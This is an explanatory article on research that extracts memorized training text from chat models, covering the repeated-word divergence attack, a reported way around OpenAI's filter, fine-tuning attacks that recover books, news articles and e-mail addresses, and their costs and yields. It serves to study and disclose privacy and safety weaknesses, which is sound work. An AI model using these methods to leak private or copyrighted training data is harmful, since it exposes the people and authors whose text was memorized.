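# Recovering memorized training data from chat models by fine-tuning

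## How can a chat model hold training text that it does not repeat?

A chat model can memorize long passages of its training text word for word and still output almost none of them in ordinary use. Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) showed this with gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples through a service open to paying customers, and afterwards up to 16.9% of the text it generated was in passages that exactly matched known web text.

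Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. With a fine-tuning API, the customer uploads the examples, and the provider runs the training without sharing the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model). Training sets can contain private and licensed text, and developers have begun to train models on medical, financial and legal documents, so it matters whether a model still holds text that it does not output.

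### From predicting text to answering questions

Language models read and write text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. In pre-training, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token at each point in a huge body of text, much of it from the web. The result is a base model, which continues a passage when given its opening, because that is all its training has rewarded. The continuation sometimes repeats a training document word for word, and by 2021 researchers had recovered about 600 such passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

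Two more training phases turn a base model into a chat model. Instruction tuning trains it on requests and suitable responses, often written as a conversation. Alignment then trains it to give answers that human raters score highly under the developer's guidelines, including declining some requests. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4 lists repeating training data among the behaviours that its safeguards should prevent. Companies mean different things by "aligned", and Nasr and colleagues deliberately give no formal definition. They rely instead on what an aligned model should not do, which in this case is reproduce its training text. Here, "aligned chat model" means a base model trained further to converse, follow instructions and decline some requests.

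The chat format is the first obstacle to getting such a model to continue a passage. The chat product wraps every message in text that the user cannot control: a system prompt with general instructions, a marker that opens the user's turn, and another that opens the assistant's. Even if the user sends a passage that breaks off in the middle of a sentence, the model receives it as a complete message from someone else, followed by the marker for its own turn, so it usually writes a reply instead of continuing the passage.

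Alignment is a separate obstacle from the chat format, and either would hinder extraction without the other. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the same work, gives the example of a user who asks ChatGPT to write out the beginning of a sentence about the BBC's staff numbers and continue it. The model answered that the user had not supplied complete information, although the researchers showed by other means that it had memorized the passage.

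### Recognizing training text when the training data is secret

The paper defines memorization using a training set X, a model with a procedure Gen that turns a prompt into output, and an adversary who has no access to X. A training example x is memorized if the adversary can construct a prompt p such that Gen(p) = x. Because this depends on finding the right prompt, a failed attempt never proves that a text is absent from the model.

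The researchers count text as memorized only if it matches verbatim for at least 50 tokens, about 38 words. They chose that length after checking news articles certain to be newer than their reference data. Apart from direct quotations, the longest accidental overlap was at most 25 tokens, and they doubled that to be safe. They also discarded degenerate strings such as runs of blank space or lists of numbers. The rule excludes much of what people might ordinarily call memory, including facts, writing styles and close paraphrases.

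OpenAI does not publish its training data, so there is no list against which to check an output. Earlier researchers had searched Google by hand. Nasr and colleagues instead merged four public collections of training text into one 9-terabyte stand-in, which they named AuxDataset:

- The Pile, 400 gigabytes of mixed material such as Wikipedia, code and web pages
- RefinedWeb, 1,080 gigabytes of web text
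- RedPajama, 2,240 gigabytes, which its makers assembled to imitate the training data of Meta's LLaMA models
- Dolma, 5,600 gigabytes, mostly web text, with some code and scientific papers

Scanning all of this for every 50-token stretch of output would take far too long, so the team sorted it beforehand into a suffix array. If the whole dataset were the word "banana", its suffixes, the strings that run from some letter to the end, would be "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana" in alphabetical order. The array stores only their starting positions, counting from zero: 5, 3, 1, 0, 4, 2. If "nan" occurs anywhere in the dataset, some suffix must begin with it. The search for that suffix starts near the middle of the list, at "anana". Since "nan" comes later in the alphabet, the first three entries drop out. The middle of the other three is "na", and "nan" comes after that too. Only "nana"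 remains, and it begins with "nan". The search took three comparisons, and each doubling of the text adds just one more, so nine trillion characters need about 43. The index for AuxDataset filled 45 terabytes, and building it and running all the searches took three weeks on one large machine.

The researchers used AuxDataset to compute a memorized-token rate, which is the share of generated tokens that lie in a 50-token sequence found in the dataset. This rate is a lower bound because AuxDataset lacks part of what OpenAI trained on and a copy with one altered word does not count. For the preprint, the team also searched the web by hand for 494 outputs. They found 150, compared with 70 in AuxDataset, though some of that gap must come from the hand search also accepting nearly verbatim copies.

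A match proves less about where the text came from, because the same passage may appear on hundreds of other pages, any of which OpenAI could have collected. A model may also complete a passage that was deleted from its training data, as Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, noted which 50-token sequences the models could complete from the first half, deleted those sequences from the training data and trained again from scratch. The retrained models still completed about 40% of the deleted sequences word for word. When the filter also removed partial overlaps, the figure fell to about 1%. Most of the sequences that the models could still complete had near-duplicates elsewhere in the data or followed a pattern that a model can extend, such as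 counting. A long match is therefore strong evidence that a model learned the passage from something very like it, but weaker evidence that one particular document was in the training set.

### A very low rate, with two possible explanations

The researchers first measured memorization in nine open models, whose weights anyone can download. They prompted each model with random five-token snippets of Wikipedia to get varied output without knowing anything about the training data. They collected a billion tokens from each model. The memorized-token rate ranged from 0.094% for OPT, a Meta model with 6.7 billion parameters, to 1.438% for a RedPajama model with 7 billion.

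For gpt-3.5-turbo, the prompt was adapted to the chat format as an instruction to write out the five tokens and continue. In one example, the output was a copy of the snippet followed by an offer to help. Over 50 million generated tokens, the memorized-token rate was 0.02%. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct is presumably similar in size and follows instructions but does not hold conversations. Its rate was at least 0.85%, about 40 times as high.

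Despite the low figure, chat models do reproduce some web text in everyday use. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) found moderately long strings from the web more often in answers to ordinary requests than in human writing. But passages of 50 tokens or more were very rare in the Wikipedia test, which can be interpreted in two ways.

Perhaps gpt-3.5-turbo had memorized little. Larger models tend to memorize more, so a very small model would give this result. Nasr and colleagues thought this unlikely, since gpt-3.5-turbo performed too well to be smaller than the open models in the test. The other explanation is that it had memorized a great deal and its chat training kept it from repeating the text. The instruct model's higher rate favours this explanation but does not settle the question. OpenAI has not disclosed the size or training data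 of either model. The contrast between them is also uncertain, because the 2025 paper describes the instruct model as not aligned, while the preprint calls it "still aligned", but much closer to a base model. Recovering memorized text from the chat model itself would provide better evidence.

### The divergence attack

That evidence came from telling gpt-3.5-turbo to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. The model repeated the word several hundred times and then drifted into unrelated text, a failure the researchers call divergence. Most of the unrelated text was nonsense, but a small part matched AuxDataset word for word.

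With $200 worth of queries, the team recovered 27,171 unique memorized strings. (The preprint and the introduction of the later version give a more cautious "over 10,000" for the same budget.) The memorized-token rate was about 150 times that of the Wikipedia prompts and three times that of the instruct model. More than 93% of the strings appeared only once, so the model was not repeating a few famous texts. The longest string, a website's terms of service, was over 4,000 characters long. Others came from novels, poems, research papers and computer code. An automated tool classed some text as a phone number or e-mail address in 9.5% of 15,309 divergent outputs.

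Nasr and colleagues could only extrapolate how much more training text there was to find. A statistical estimate from the strings already recovered gave at least 1.5 million distinct 50-token sequences, but they thought this was far too low because the sample was so small. By analogy with an open model, they roughly guessed that there were hundreds of millions of sequences, or around a gigabyte of text.

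The researchers used the recovered strings to test suppression directly, since they knew the chat model could produce them. They took the 1,000 longest, cut off the last 50 tokens of each and prompted the model with the rest. The chat model supplied the exact ending for 3.5% of the strings, while the instruct model, given the same prompts, did so for 75%. The chat model's low rate on these strings therefore cannot be explained by a lack of memorization, and an ordinary test would have missed nearly all of what it had memorized. Both models had memorized the same strings, which also suggests that the strings came from pre-training, because OpenAI probably fine-tuned the two models on different data.

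The amount of memorized text depended heavily on the repeated word, with "company" yielding over 164 times as much as "know". Some words led to divergence less often, and others led to it but produced less training text afterwards. Only single-token words worked in the preprint's tests. In the instruct model, whose token probabilities OpenAI did publish, the probability of repeating a single-token word again fell abruptly from 90% to below 0.1% after about 250 repetitions. For words of two or three tokens, it stayed above 99% for thousands of repetitions.

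The researchers guessed that a long run of one token acts like the special marker that separates documents in pre-training. A model learns to disregard everything before that marker and start afresh. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) later traced a mechanism in open models such as LLaMA-2. These models give the first token of any text an outsized share of attention. An early layer marks that token, and a later neuron amplifies it. The early layer also marks a long run of identical tokens, so the model amplifies the whole run and its output diverges.

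This explains why a model diverges, but not why it should then produce training text, and most models do not. Nasr and colleagues tried the attack on 12 open models. All of them diverged, and the smaller of two Pythia models did so 85.3% of the time. But the Pythia models then produced memorized text in less than 0.05% of cases, and LLaMA with 65 billion parameters in less than 0.14%, although Wikipedia prompts show that these models have memorized plenty. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro diverged in 44% of 3,750 attempts, which cost $113. Training text made up 0.35% of the tokens in those divergent outputs and came from 23 documents. Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the same test on later models. They diverged about 59% of the time, and roughly 0.2% of the resulting text counted as memorized, much of it boilerplate. *Retracing the Past* (2025) also found that asking a model to repeat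 something does not reliably make it diverge. So if this attack recovers little training text, that is only weak evidence that the model has memorized little.

### Disclosure, patches and the two versions of the paper

The team noticed the behaviour on July 11, 2023, reported it to OpenAI on August 30 and allowed 90 days for a fix before publishing in November. 404 Media reported on December 4, in *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service Violation*, that ChatGPT had begun to flag such requests. OpenAI also started to block prompts that repeat a single token many times. In *Bye Bye Bye*, Breitenbach and Wood (2024), two Dropbox engineers, describe a form of repetition that this filter missed. It also drew memorized text from GPT-4, where Nasr and colleagues report that their own version of the attack had failed. Dropbox told OpenAI on January 24, 2024, and its engineers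 saw a broader filter in operation five days later. These filters block particular prompts but do not remove the memorized text from the model.

The work appeared in two versions with nearly the same title, so later accounts can easily misdate its results. The November 2023 preprint presents the divergence attack, but has no fine-tuning attack in its main text or experimental appendices. The fine-tuning attack, which trains the chat model to complete text instead of conversing, appears in the version published at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference. Javier Rando, who ran the fine-tuning experiments, is an author of that version only. The experiments are older than this publication date suggests, since the paper dates the development of both attacks to late 2023 and early 2024. Newer models have since replaced the versions of ChatGPT on which the attacks worked, but *Extracting books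 from production language models* (2026), which reports tests from August and September 2025, concludes that training text can still be extracted from commercial models despite their safeguards.

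## How did fine-tuning bring the text back, and how much came out?

The divergence attack showed that gpt-3.5-turbo still held its memorized text, but it relied on a malfunction that rarely has the same effect in other models. Nasr and colleagues wanted a more principled way to get past the chat training, so they fine-tuned the chat model to continue text again, as a base model does. If chat training had only hidden the text memorized in pre-training, this fine-tuning should make the model produce it.

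OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune gpt-3.5-turbo in August 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates* suggests uses such as making the model always answer in German, return data in a fixed format or write in a company's own tone. Training the model to complete text is similar because it also changes the form of the answers.

### Training on 1,000 openings and their continuations

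The researchers made two sets of 1,000 examples. PileSubset consists of randomly chosen documents from the Pile, which anyone could download. DivergentSubset consists of randomly chosen strings that the divergence attack had already extracted from gpt-3.5-turbo, so the researchers knew the model had memorized them.

Each example in both sets was a short conversation in which the user's message was the first four to six tokens of a text and the assistant's answer was the whole text, including those tokens. A system prompt described the assistant as one that generates data from a given prefix. In one example from the Pile, the user's message is the start of a biology abstract, cut off mid-word, and the answer is the full abstract. This training kept the chat format but taught the model to respond to a fragment by continuing it.

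Fine-tuning cost $3 for gpt-3.5-turbo and $30 for gpt-4. The $3 is consistent with OpenAI's launch price of $0.008 per thousand training tokens. At that rate, $3 pays for 375,000 tokens, or three passes over 1,000 texts of 125 tokens each. Any paying customer could fine-tune gpt-3.5-turbo, but for gpt-4, OpenAI gave the team limited researcher access and free credits.

The researchers measured the effect with the earlier Wikipedia test. They gave each model 1,000 random five-token snippets, let it generate up to 512 tokens from each, and searched for the output in AuxDataset. They did not count sequences that also appeared in the fine-tuning examples.

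### From three answers in a thousand to 237

The table gives the results for OpenAI's models. The second column of numbers counts each memorized sequence only once, even if the model produced it several times.

| Model | Memorized-token rate | Counting each sequence once | Answers with memorized text |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 2.48% | 2.14% | 4.76% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, unmodified | 0.08% | 0.08% | 0.29% |
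| gpt-3.5-turbo, PileSubset | 4.27% | 4.02% | 10.23% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, DivergentSubset | 16.87% | 16.61% | 23.73% |
| gpt-4, unmodified | 0.60% | 0.60% | 0.97% |
| gpt-4, PileSubset | 4.8% | 4.62% | 11.49% |
| gpt-4, DivergentSubset | 11.35% | 11.18% | 20.46% |

Out of 1,000 prompts, the unmodified gpt-3.5-turbo gave about three answers that contained memorized text. After fine-tuning on PileSubset it gave about 102, and after fine-tuning on DivergentSubset about 237. Counting each sequence only once barely lowers these rates, so the model was not just repeating a handful of famous texts.

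Most answers began with text that matched nothing in AuxDataset and moved into a memorized passage later. The first memorized token came at position 71 on average for gpt-3.5-turbo and 104 for gpt-4. The Wikipedia snippets were usually not the openings of the recovered documents. The median memorized passage was about 500 characters long, and the longest was 2,610. That is roughly as much as 512 tokens can hold, so the limit on answer length probably cut some passages short.

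Fine-tuning on DivergentSubset yielded about four times as many memorized tokens as PileSubset from gpt-3.5-turbo, but only 2.4 times as many from gpt-4. The gain may have been smaller on gpt-4 because all the strings in DivergentSubset came from gpt-3.5-turbo, as the team's divergence attack had failed on gpt-4. Still, PileSubset required no earlier attack, and fine-tuning on it was enough to make the chat model produce more memorized text than the instruct model.

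### Why the increase is both "210×" and "over 900×"

Nasr and colleagues describe the 16.87% rate as a 210-fold increase over the unmodified gpt-3.5-turbo in one place and as a more than 900-fold increase in another. The two figures differ because the unmodified model's rate comes from different experiments. It was 0.08% in the test with 1,000 prompts, which gives a ratio of about 211, and 0.02% in the earlier Wikipedia test, which ran to 50 million tokens. Dividing by exactly 0.02 gives only about 840, so the unrounded rate must have been below 0.0188% for the ratio to pass 900.

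Neither baseline is ideal. The 0.08% comes from about three answers, and chance could easily have made that one or six. There is far more text behind the 0.02%, but it comes from a different run than the fine-tuned models. Chance may not fully explain the gap between the two, because the instruct model shows a similar gap, with 2.48% on the 1,000 prompts compared with at least 0.85% before. About 48 of its answers contained memorized text, too many for a threefold difference to be luck. The two set-ups probably differed in some detail, such as the length of the answers.

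Multiples of a very small number are a poor guide to the size of the effect. The same attack increased gpt-4's rate only 19-fold, mostly because the unmodified model's rate was higher. The absolute rates are easier to interpret. After fine-tuning on DivergentSubset, about one in six tokens from gpt-3.5-turbo lay in a memorized passage, up from fewer than one in a thousand.

### Was the model repeating its fine-tuning examples?

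The researchers had just fine-tuned the models on web text, and the models might recite that text. This would produce many matches without revealing anything from pre-training, because both sets of fine-tuning examples overlap with AuxDataset. PileSubset comes from one of the collections that make up AuxDataset, and the strings in DivergentSubset had qualified as memorized by matching text in AuxDataset.

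The researchers had excluded sequences found in the fine-tuning data from the count, but they also checked how often these occurred. They searched the fine-tuning data for every window of 50 consecutive tokens in the output, including overlapping windows. After training on DivergentSubset, gpt-3.5-turbo did not produce any windows from its examples. gpt-4 produced 94 out of 195,382 distinct windows, or 0.048%, and these were gibberish lists of two-letter strings in alphabetical order. The paper's main text reports no overlap for models trained on DivergentSubset, which is strictly true only of gpt-3.5-turbo. For PileSubset, Nasr and colleagues give no count and write only that repeats were very rare.

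This check finds only exact copies, so it would miss a slightly altered example. But a model that had learned to recite its fine-tuning examples would surely get some of them exactly right, and gpt-3.5-turbo got none. The matches are therefore very likely text from pre-training. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) later tested newer models and also recovered long passages from books kept out of the fine-tuning data.

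### Recovering a chosen document

The extraction described so far was untargeted, since both the prompts and the text that came back were random. A publisher, or someone whose private letter had ended up on the web, would care more about targeted extraction, in which the attacker has the beginning of a document and wants the rest. The attacker can use that beginning as the prompt, because the fine-tuned model continues whatever text it receives.

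The researchers changed the training format for this purpose. They took up to 5,000 characters from the start of each of 1,000 documents and split the text at a random point between the 20th character and the middle. They used the first part as the user's message and the rest as the answer, which no longer repeated the opening. This taught the model to continue a text from openings of very different lengths. For the test, they cut other documents between a quarter and three quarters of the way through, gave the model the first part, and checked whether its next 50 tokens were identical to the original.

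The researchers first tested the fine-tuned gpt-3.5-turbo on strings from the divergence attack that they had held back from the fine-tuning. It continued over 75% of them exactly. In the earlier test on such strings, the unmodified chat model continued 3.5% and the instruct model 75%. The comparison is rough because the two tests cut the strings at different points. Still, fine-tuning seems to have removed nearly all of the suppression that separated the chat model from the instruct model.

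These strings were an easy case, since the researchers already knew that gpt-3.5-turbo could produce them. They also tested excerpts from published books and highly toxic documents from the Pile, which OpenAI might have trained on and which would raise legal or ethical problems if they came out. In both cases, the model continued about 4% of the texts exactly for 50 tokens, and 2.5% for 75 tokens. The fine-tuned gpt-4 did so for about 6% of the book excerpts. It was also slightly better than gpt-3.5-turbo at completing the known memorized strings, although it had produced less memorized text from random prompts after training on DivergentSubset. A low rate on random prompts therefore does not mean that a model has memorized less.

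The figures of 4% and 6% are lower bounds on how much of its training text a model can be made to continue, because nobody outside OpenAI knows which of the tested documents were in the training data. If only a quarter of the book excerpts were, the 4% would amount to 16% of the excerpts the model could have memorized. The test was also strict, since the team tried each document at only one point and counted a single different word within the next 50 tokens as a failure. However, the team picked these texts for their sensitivity, so the percentages are weak evidence about ordinary web pages.

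#### Articles from The New York Times

In a separate test, Nasr and colleagues used articles from the lawsuit that The New York Times filed against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over the use of its journalism. They gave the models each article's title and first 400 characters. For many articles, the fine-tuned gpt-4 reproduced the text that followed. The researchers left out the fine-tuned gpt-3.5-turbo because a filter cut off its output when it began to reproduce one of the articles.

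The models recovered random Times articles from the same period less often than the articles in the newspaper's lawsuit. How the newspaper chose its examples helps explain the difference. *One Hundred Examples of GPT-4 Memorizing Content from The New York Times* (2023), an exhibit to its complaint, presents articles whose endings GPT-4 had already reproduced in large part when given their beginnings. Articles chosen this way will naturally do well in a test of memorization. They show how completely a model can reproduce some of the newspaper's work, but the random articles are a better guide to how much of the rest it can reproduce.

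### How the two attacks compare

Fine-tuning on DivergentSubset produced 5.9 times as many memorized tokens, as a share of output, as the divergence attack did overall. The divergence attack could do better with a well-chosen word, however. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, a blog post that accompanied the preprint, reports that over 5% of output was memorized in the attack's strongest configuration. Fine-tuning on DivergentSubset produced about three times that share, but it needs the divergence attack to supply its examples. Fine-tuning on PileSubset, which does not, reached 4.27%.

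The fine-tuning attack is cheap to start, at $3 compared with the $200 the team spent on the divergence attack, but it is not clearly cheaper per piece of text recovered. The divergence attack recovered 27,171 unique strings, or about 136 per dollar. Fine-tuning produced 237 answers with memorized text, or 79 per dollar if the $3 covered the whole experiment. If the $3 covered only the training, generating 1,000 full-length answers would add about $8 at OpenAI's launch price for output from a fine-tuned model, lowering the yield to about 20 per dollar. These figures are rough because an answer can contain several strings and the team was not trying to minimize costs in either case.

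A clearer advantage of fine-tuning is control, since the attacker can ask for the rest of a particular article by supplying its beginning. The divergence attack doesn't allow this. The attacker can only choose the repeated word, which loosely influences the output. For example, "book" and "poem" led to passages from novels and whole poems.

Fine-tuning also worked on more of the tested models than the divergence attack, which recovered a great deal from gpt-3.5-turbo, very little from Gemini 1.5 Pro and nothing from gpt-4. Fine-tuning worked on both OpenAI models and, less strongly, on Meta's open LLaMA-2 chat models. The team did not try it on Gemini. Unlike the divergence attack, it requires the provider to let the attacker fine-tune the model.

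In their blog post, the researchers distinguish an exploit, one particular way of attacking a system, from the vulnerability that makes it possible. A filter for repeated words stops one exploit. The fine-tuning attack is another, and it is much harder to filter because the training examples can be ordinary documents and the prompts afterwards are ordinary fragments of text. Nasr and colleagues expected it to be hard to stop without significant changes to fine-tuning APIs. The models they attacked are no longer available, because OpenAI's *Deprecations* set October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-3.5-turbo, gpt-4 and their fine-tuned versions. OpenAI has also restricted self-serve fine-tuning and will stop accepting new jobs from its remaining customers on January 6, 2027.

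The divergence attack appears to expose more phone numbers and e-mail addresses than fine-tuning does. The automated tool flagged them in 9.5% of divergent outputs. After fine-tuning on DivergentSubset, it flagged four across three of gpt-3.5-turbo's answers and one in each of two gpt-4 answers, out of about 1,000 answers per model. After fine-tuning on PileSubset, it flagged none. The tool makes mistakes, and a number that looks like a phone number may not belong to anyone. For the preprint, Nasr and colleagues also counted names, postal addresses and birthdays, and checked the candidates against AuxDataset. They found memorized personal information in 16.9% of about 15,000 divergent outputs, which matches the memorized-token rate after fine-tuning only by coincidence. They published no such broader count for the fine-tuned models, so the few cases found there cover only phone numbers and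 e-mail addresses in a much smaller sample. Those cases also came from random prompts, whereas an attacker who already had the beginning of a document containing someone's details could try to extract the rest.

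## Why does so little fine-tuning suffice, and does the effect hold in later models?

Since the recovered text very likely came from pre-training, fine-tuning only had to change what the models did with it. It could have done so in at least three ways:

- It removes the chat behaviour, and the base model shows through.
- It teaches the model to favour memorized text over new text.
- It restores links between a prompt and a stored passage that later training had weakened.

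These explanations can all be true, but they lead to different predictions. If fine-tuning only removes the chat behaviour, the model should end up close to its base model, and any examples in the right format should work. If it teaches a preference, examples the model has memorized should work best, and could even make it reproduce more training data than the base model does. If it restores weakened links, text from pre-training should work better than similar text the model has never seen.

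### Does the base model simply show through?

Researchers already knew that a little fine-tuning can undo chat training. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning an aligned model on ten harmful examples could make it comply with harmful requests, and that even fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken its safeguards. Fine-tuning on web text may therefore have undone gpt-3.5-turbo's refusal training as well as its tendency to reply in chat form.

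Nasr and colleagues cannot say whether the chat format or the refusal training had kept the model from outputting memorized text. To find out, they would have needed to turn off the chat format but keep the refusal training, which OpenAI's chat models do not allow. Their experiments with open chat models do not include that comparison either.

Those open models do allow a different test, because Meta released LLaMA-2 in both a base and a chat version, while the base model of gpt-3.5-turbo is not public. Nasr and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version on the same two sets of examples and gave every model the same 1,000 Wikipedia snippets. The table shows the memorized-token rates for models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

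| LLaMA-2 version | 7 billion | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.7% | 1.4% | 4.11% |
| Chat, unmodified | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chat, PileSubset | 0.06% | 0.1% | 0.12% |
| Chat, DivergentSubset | 0.3% | 0.95% | 1.44% |

The unmodified chat models gave no answers with memorized text. The largest one gave about four such answers after fine-tuning on PileSubset and 37 after fine-tuning on DivergentSubset, compared with 96 from the base model. At best, fine-tuning restored about a third of the base model's memorized-token rate.

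gpt-3.5-turbo, by contrast, overtook the instruct model with either set of examples, and produced nearly seven times as much memorized text after fine-tuning on DivergentSubset. A simple return to base-model behaviour does not easily explain why one model falls well short of its comparison and the other goes far past it.

The comparison for gpt-3.5-turbo is weaker, though, because the instruct model is not a base model. The true base model might produce much more memorized text than either. gpt-3.5-turbo may also have more memorized text to recover. Nasr and colleagues speculate that OpenAI trained it on the same data many times. They found that the share of training data they could extract from models with 2.8 and 4.2 billion parameters rose with the number of passes over the data.

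The fine-tuning method may also have differed, since OpenAI does not disclose what its API does. Nasr and colleagues guessed that it uses something like low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. They used LoRA for LLaMA-2 and made ten passes over the examples. The price of the gpt-3.5-turbo run is consistent with only three passes, so too little training probably does not explain LLaMA-2's weaker result.

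### Does it teach the model to favour memorized text?

Fine-tuning on DivergentSubset produced four times as many memorized tokens from gpt-3.5-turbo as fine-tuning on PileSubset, and 12 times as many from the largest LLaMA-2 model. The two datasets had the same format, so format alone does not explain the difference.

gpt-3.5-turbo had memorized every string in DivergentSubset, but it may not have memorized a random document from the Pile. Training on memorized strings rewards the model for answers it can produce by recall, so it may learn to rely on recall more generally.

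But these strings came from an OpenAI model, and fine-tuning on them also worked on Meta's LLaMA-2. Both companies probably trained on the same widely copied web pages, so LLaMA-2 may have memorized many of the same strings. The models may also have learned only to write the kind of text common on such pages, such as licences and standard terms. They would then produce more memorized text because they were writing a different kind of text, not because they had become more likely to recall what they had memorized. The results are consistent with both explanations.

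### Does it restore weakened links?

*The Janus Interface* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2023) argues that fine-tuning brings back information that a model seems to have lost. Neural networks often get worse at an old task when they learn a new one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A little retraining on the old task can quickly restore their performance, and Chen and colleagues suspected that personal details in language models behave the same way.

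They fine-tuned gpt-3.5-turbo on ten pairs of names and e-mail addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of about 500,000 e-mails from the energy company's staff. They then asked for the addresses of 1,000 other people in the corpus, and the model got 69.9% right. Fine-tuning on a hundred pairs did no better, with 65.8% right.

Getting past the model's refusals was not enough to produce these addresses. Chen and colleagues also tried jailbreaks, prompts written to get around refusals, on the model without fine-tuning. It answered every time and gave an address for 83.4% of the names, but none was correct. Adding five known name-address pairs to the prompt did not help.

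#### Recall or guesswork?

However, a model can give a correct address without having memorized it. Many company addresses combine a first name, a surname and the company's domain, so a model that has learned this pattern can produce addresses that were not in its training data. Chen and colleagues recognized this problem but checked for it only on GPT-2. With 30 example pairs, the largest GPT-2 model gave 35.19% of all the addresses correctly, but only 3.71% of those outside Enron's own domain. The lower figure is still about 20 times the rate without fine-tuning, so some of the effect remains, though most of it disappears.

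In another of their tests, the model readily picked up a pattern. When all the example addresses were at yahoo.com, nearly 90% of the addresses it then produced were too.

The figure of nearly 70% for gpt-3.5-turbo therefore mixes recall and guesswork in unknown proportions. One result suggests that the model was not only guessing. After fine-tuning on 100 pairs, LLaMA-2 7B gave an address for 98.2% of the names and got none right. Chen and colleagues suggest that Meta had left the Enron e-mails out of LLaMA-2's training data, which would explain why it could not recall the addresses. But if the pattern were so easy to learn, it should still have guessed a few correctly.

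#### Looking inside GPT-2

The better evidence for restored links comes from examining a model's internals. Chen and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on pairs from the Enron corpus, then on Wikipedia articles until it had apparently forgotten the pairs. Finally, they fine-tuned it on a few of the original pairs.

At each stage, they compared how the model represented pairs they had left out of the last step. Their measure, centred kernel alignment, scores the similarity of two sets of internal representations from 0 to 1. The forgetting had left most layers largely intact and mainly changed the last one. Fine-tuning on as little as 0.1% of the pairs brought that layer most of the way back.

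Pairs of the same kind that the model had never seen did not restore the representations in this way, as the restored-links account predicts. But the experiment used a tiny model and made it forget by training it on Wikipedia, which is quite unlike chat training. The result shows that a network can work this way, but it doesn't show that gpt-3.5-turbo did.

### Novels from plot summaries

The models in these experiments are old. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, covers three later ones: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. Liu and Mireshghallah fine-tuned them to turn plot summaries into prose, a task that a maker of writing software might choose innocently.

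They cut novels and other books into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarize each in about half the length. In each training example, the message contained the summary, the author's name and a word count, and the answer was the original excerpt. They then gave the fine-tuned models summaries of books left out of the training. Nasr and colleagues' targeted attack needs the beginning of a document, but here the models had only a description of what happens in the passage.

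The test covered 81 books by 47 authors. For 30 of the books, Liu and Mireshghallah fine-tuned the models on other works by the same author. For the remaining 51, by 32 authors, they fine-tuned the models only on novels by Haruki Murakami.

Training on Murakami's books led the models to reproduce text by unrelated authors. On average, they reproduced 48.5% of the words in each book, by a generous measure described below. The average was 35.2% when the training books and the test book had the same author. This difference does not show that training on Murakami works better, because the two groups contain different books, and the second includes best-sellers such as *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games*. The models generally reproduced more text from books with more ratings on Goodreads.

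Liu and Mireshghallah also repeated the test with five randomly chosen pairs of training and test authors. The results differed by only about 3% on average from those after training on Murakami. How much of a book the model reproduces seems to depend mostly on the book, and hardly on which novelist's work was used for fine-tuning.

#### What it means to reproduce 90% of a book

The paper's abstract reports coverage of up to 85–90% of a book. Liu and Mireshghallah define coverage as the share of a book's words that the model reproduced in at least one output. They sampled 100 outputs for every excerpt and marked each run of five or more words that also appeared anywhere in the book. After removing phrases that were already in the summary, they pooled the marks from all the outputs. The average book had about 300 excerpts, so each model's score for it draws on roughly 30,000 outputs.

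A book with 90% coverage is therefore not one continuous copy. The table shows the difference for GPT-4o after fine-tuning on Murakami.

| Book | Coverage | Longest passage in one output | Longest passage after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline* | 91.9% | 394 words | 1,785 words |
| *Twilight* | 85.9% | 462 words | 2,412 words |
| *The Hunger Games* | 79.2% | 467 words | 3,761 words |
| *Between the World and Me* | 53.8% | 354 words | 1,668 words |
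| *Beach Read* | 38.0% | 17 words | 57 words |

In the tests on unrelated authors, 76.6% of the covered words lay in runs of five to nine words, and 5.6% lay in runs of 50 or more. Since average coverage was 48.5%, only about 3% of a typical book came out in runs of 50 or more words. The 50-token rule (about 38 words) that Nasr and colleagues used would exclude most of the covered words.

For some books, however, GPT-4o's output reproduced much of the text. Passages of 50 words or more covered 68.9% of *Coraline* and 43.6% of both *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games*. A model would not produce 400 words of an existing novel by chance.

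Low coverage scores are harder to interpret. To estimate how much coverage arises by chance, Liu and Mireshghallah compared books with outputs that the fine-tuned models had written for unrelated books, and found an average of 11.1%. But an output that follows a book's plot scene by scene is likely to share more phrases with it, even without memorization, than an output about a different story. A better control would be a novel published after the model was trained. Without one, it is difficult to tell how much of the 38% for *Beach Read* is memorized and how much is ordinary phrasing that any writer might use for the same scene.

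Liu and Mireshghallah checked whether the summaries revealed the text. They found almost no correlation between how closely a summary matched its excerpt and the length of the longest passage the model reproduced. Given the same summaries, the unmodified GPT-4o averaged only 7.4% coverage and never copied more than 26 words in a row.

#### Virginia Woolf and the synthetic stories

Liu and Mireshghallah also tested whether the content of the examples matters. They fine-tuned one version of the models on Virginia Woolf's out-of-copyright novels, which are all over the web and were almost certainly in the training data. Separately, they fine-tuned another version on 5,736 machine-written stories under an invented author's name, the same number of examples as in the Murakami set. They tested both versions on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*.

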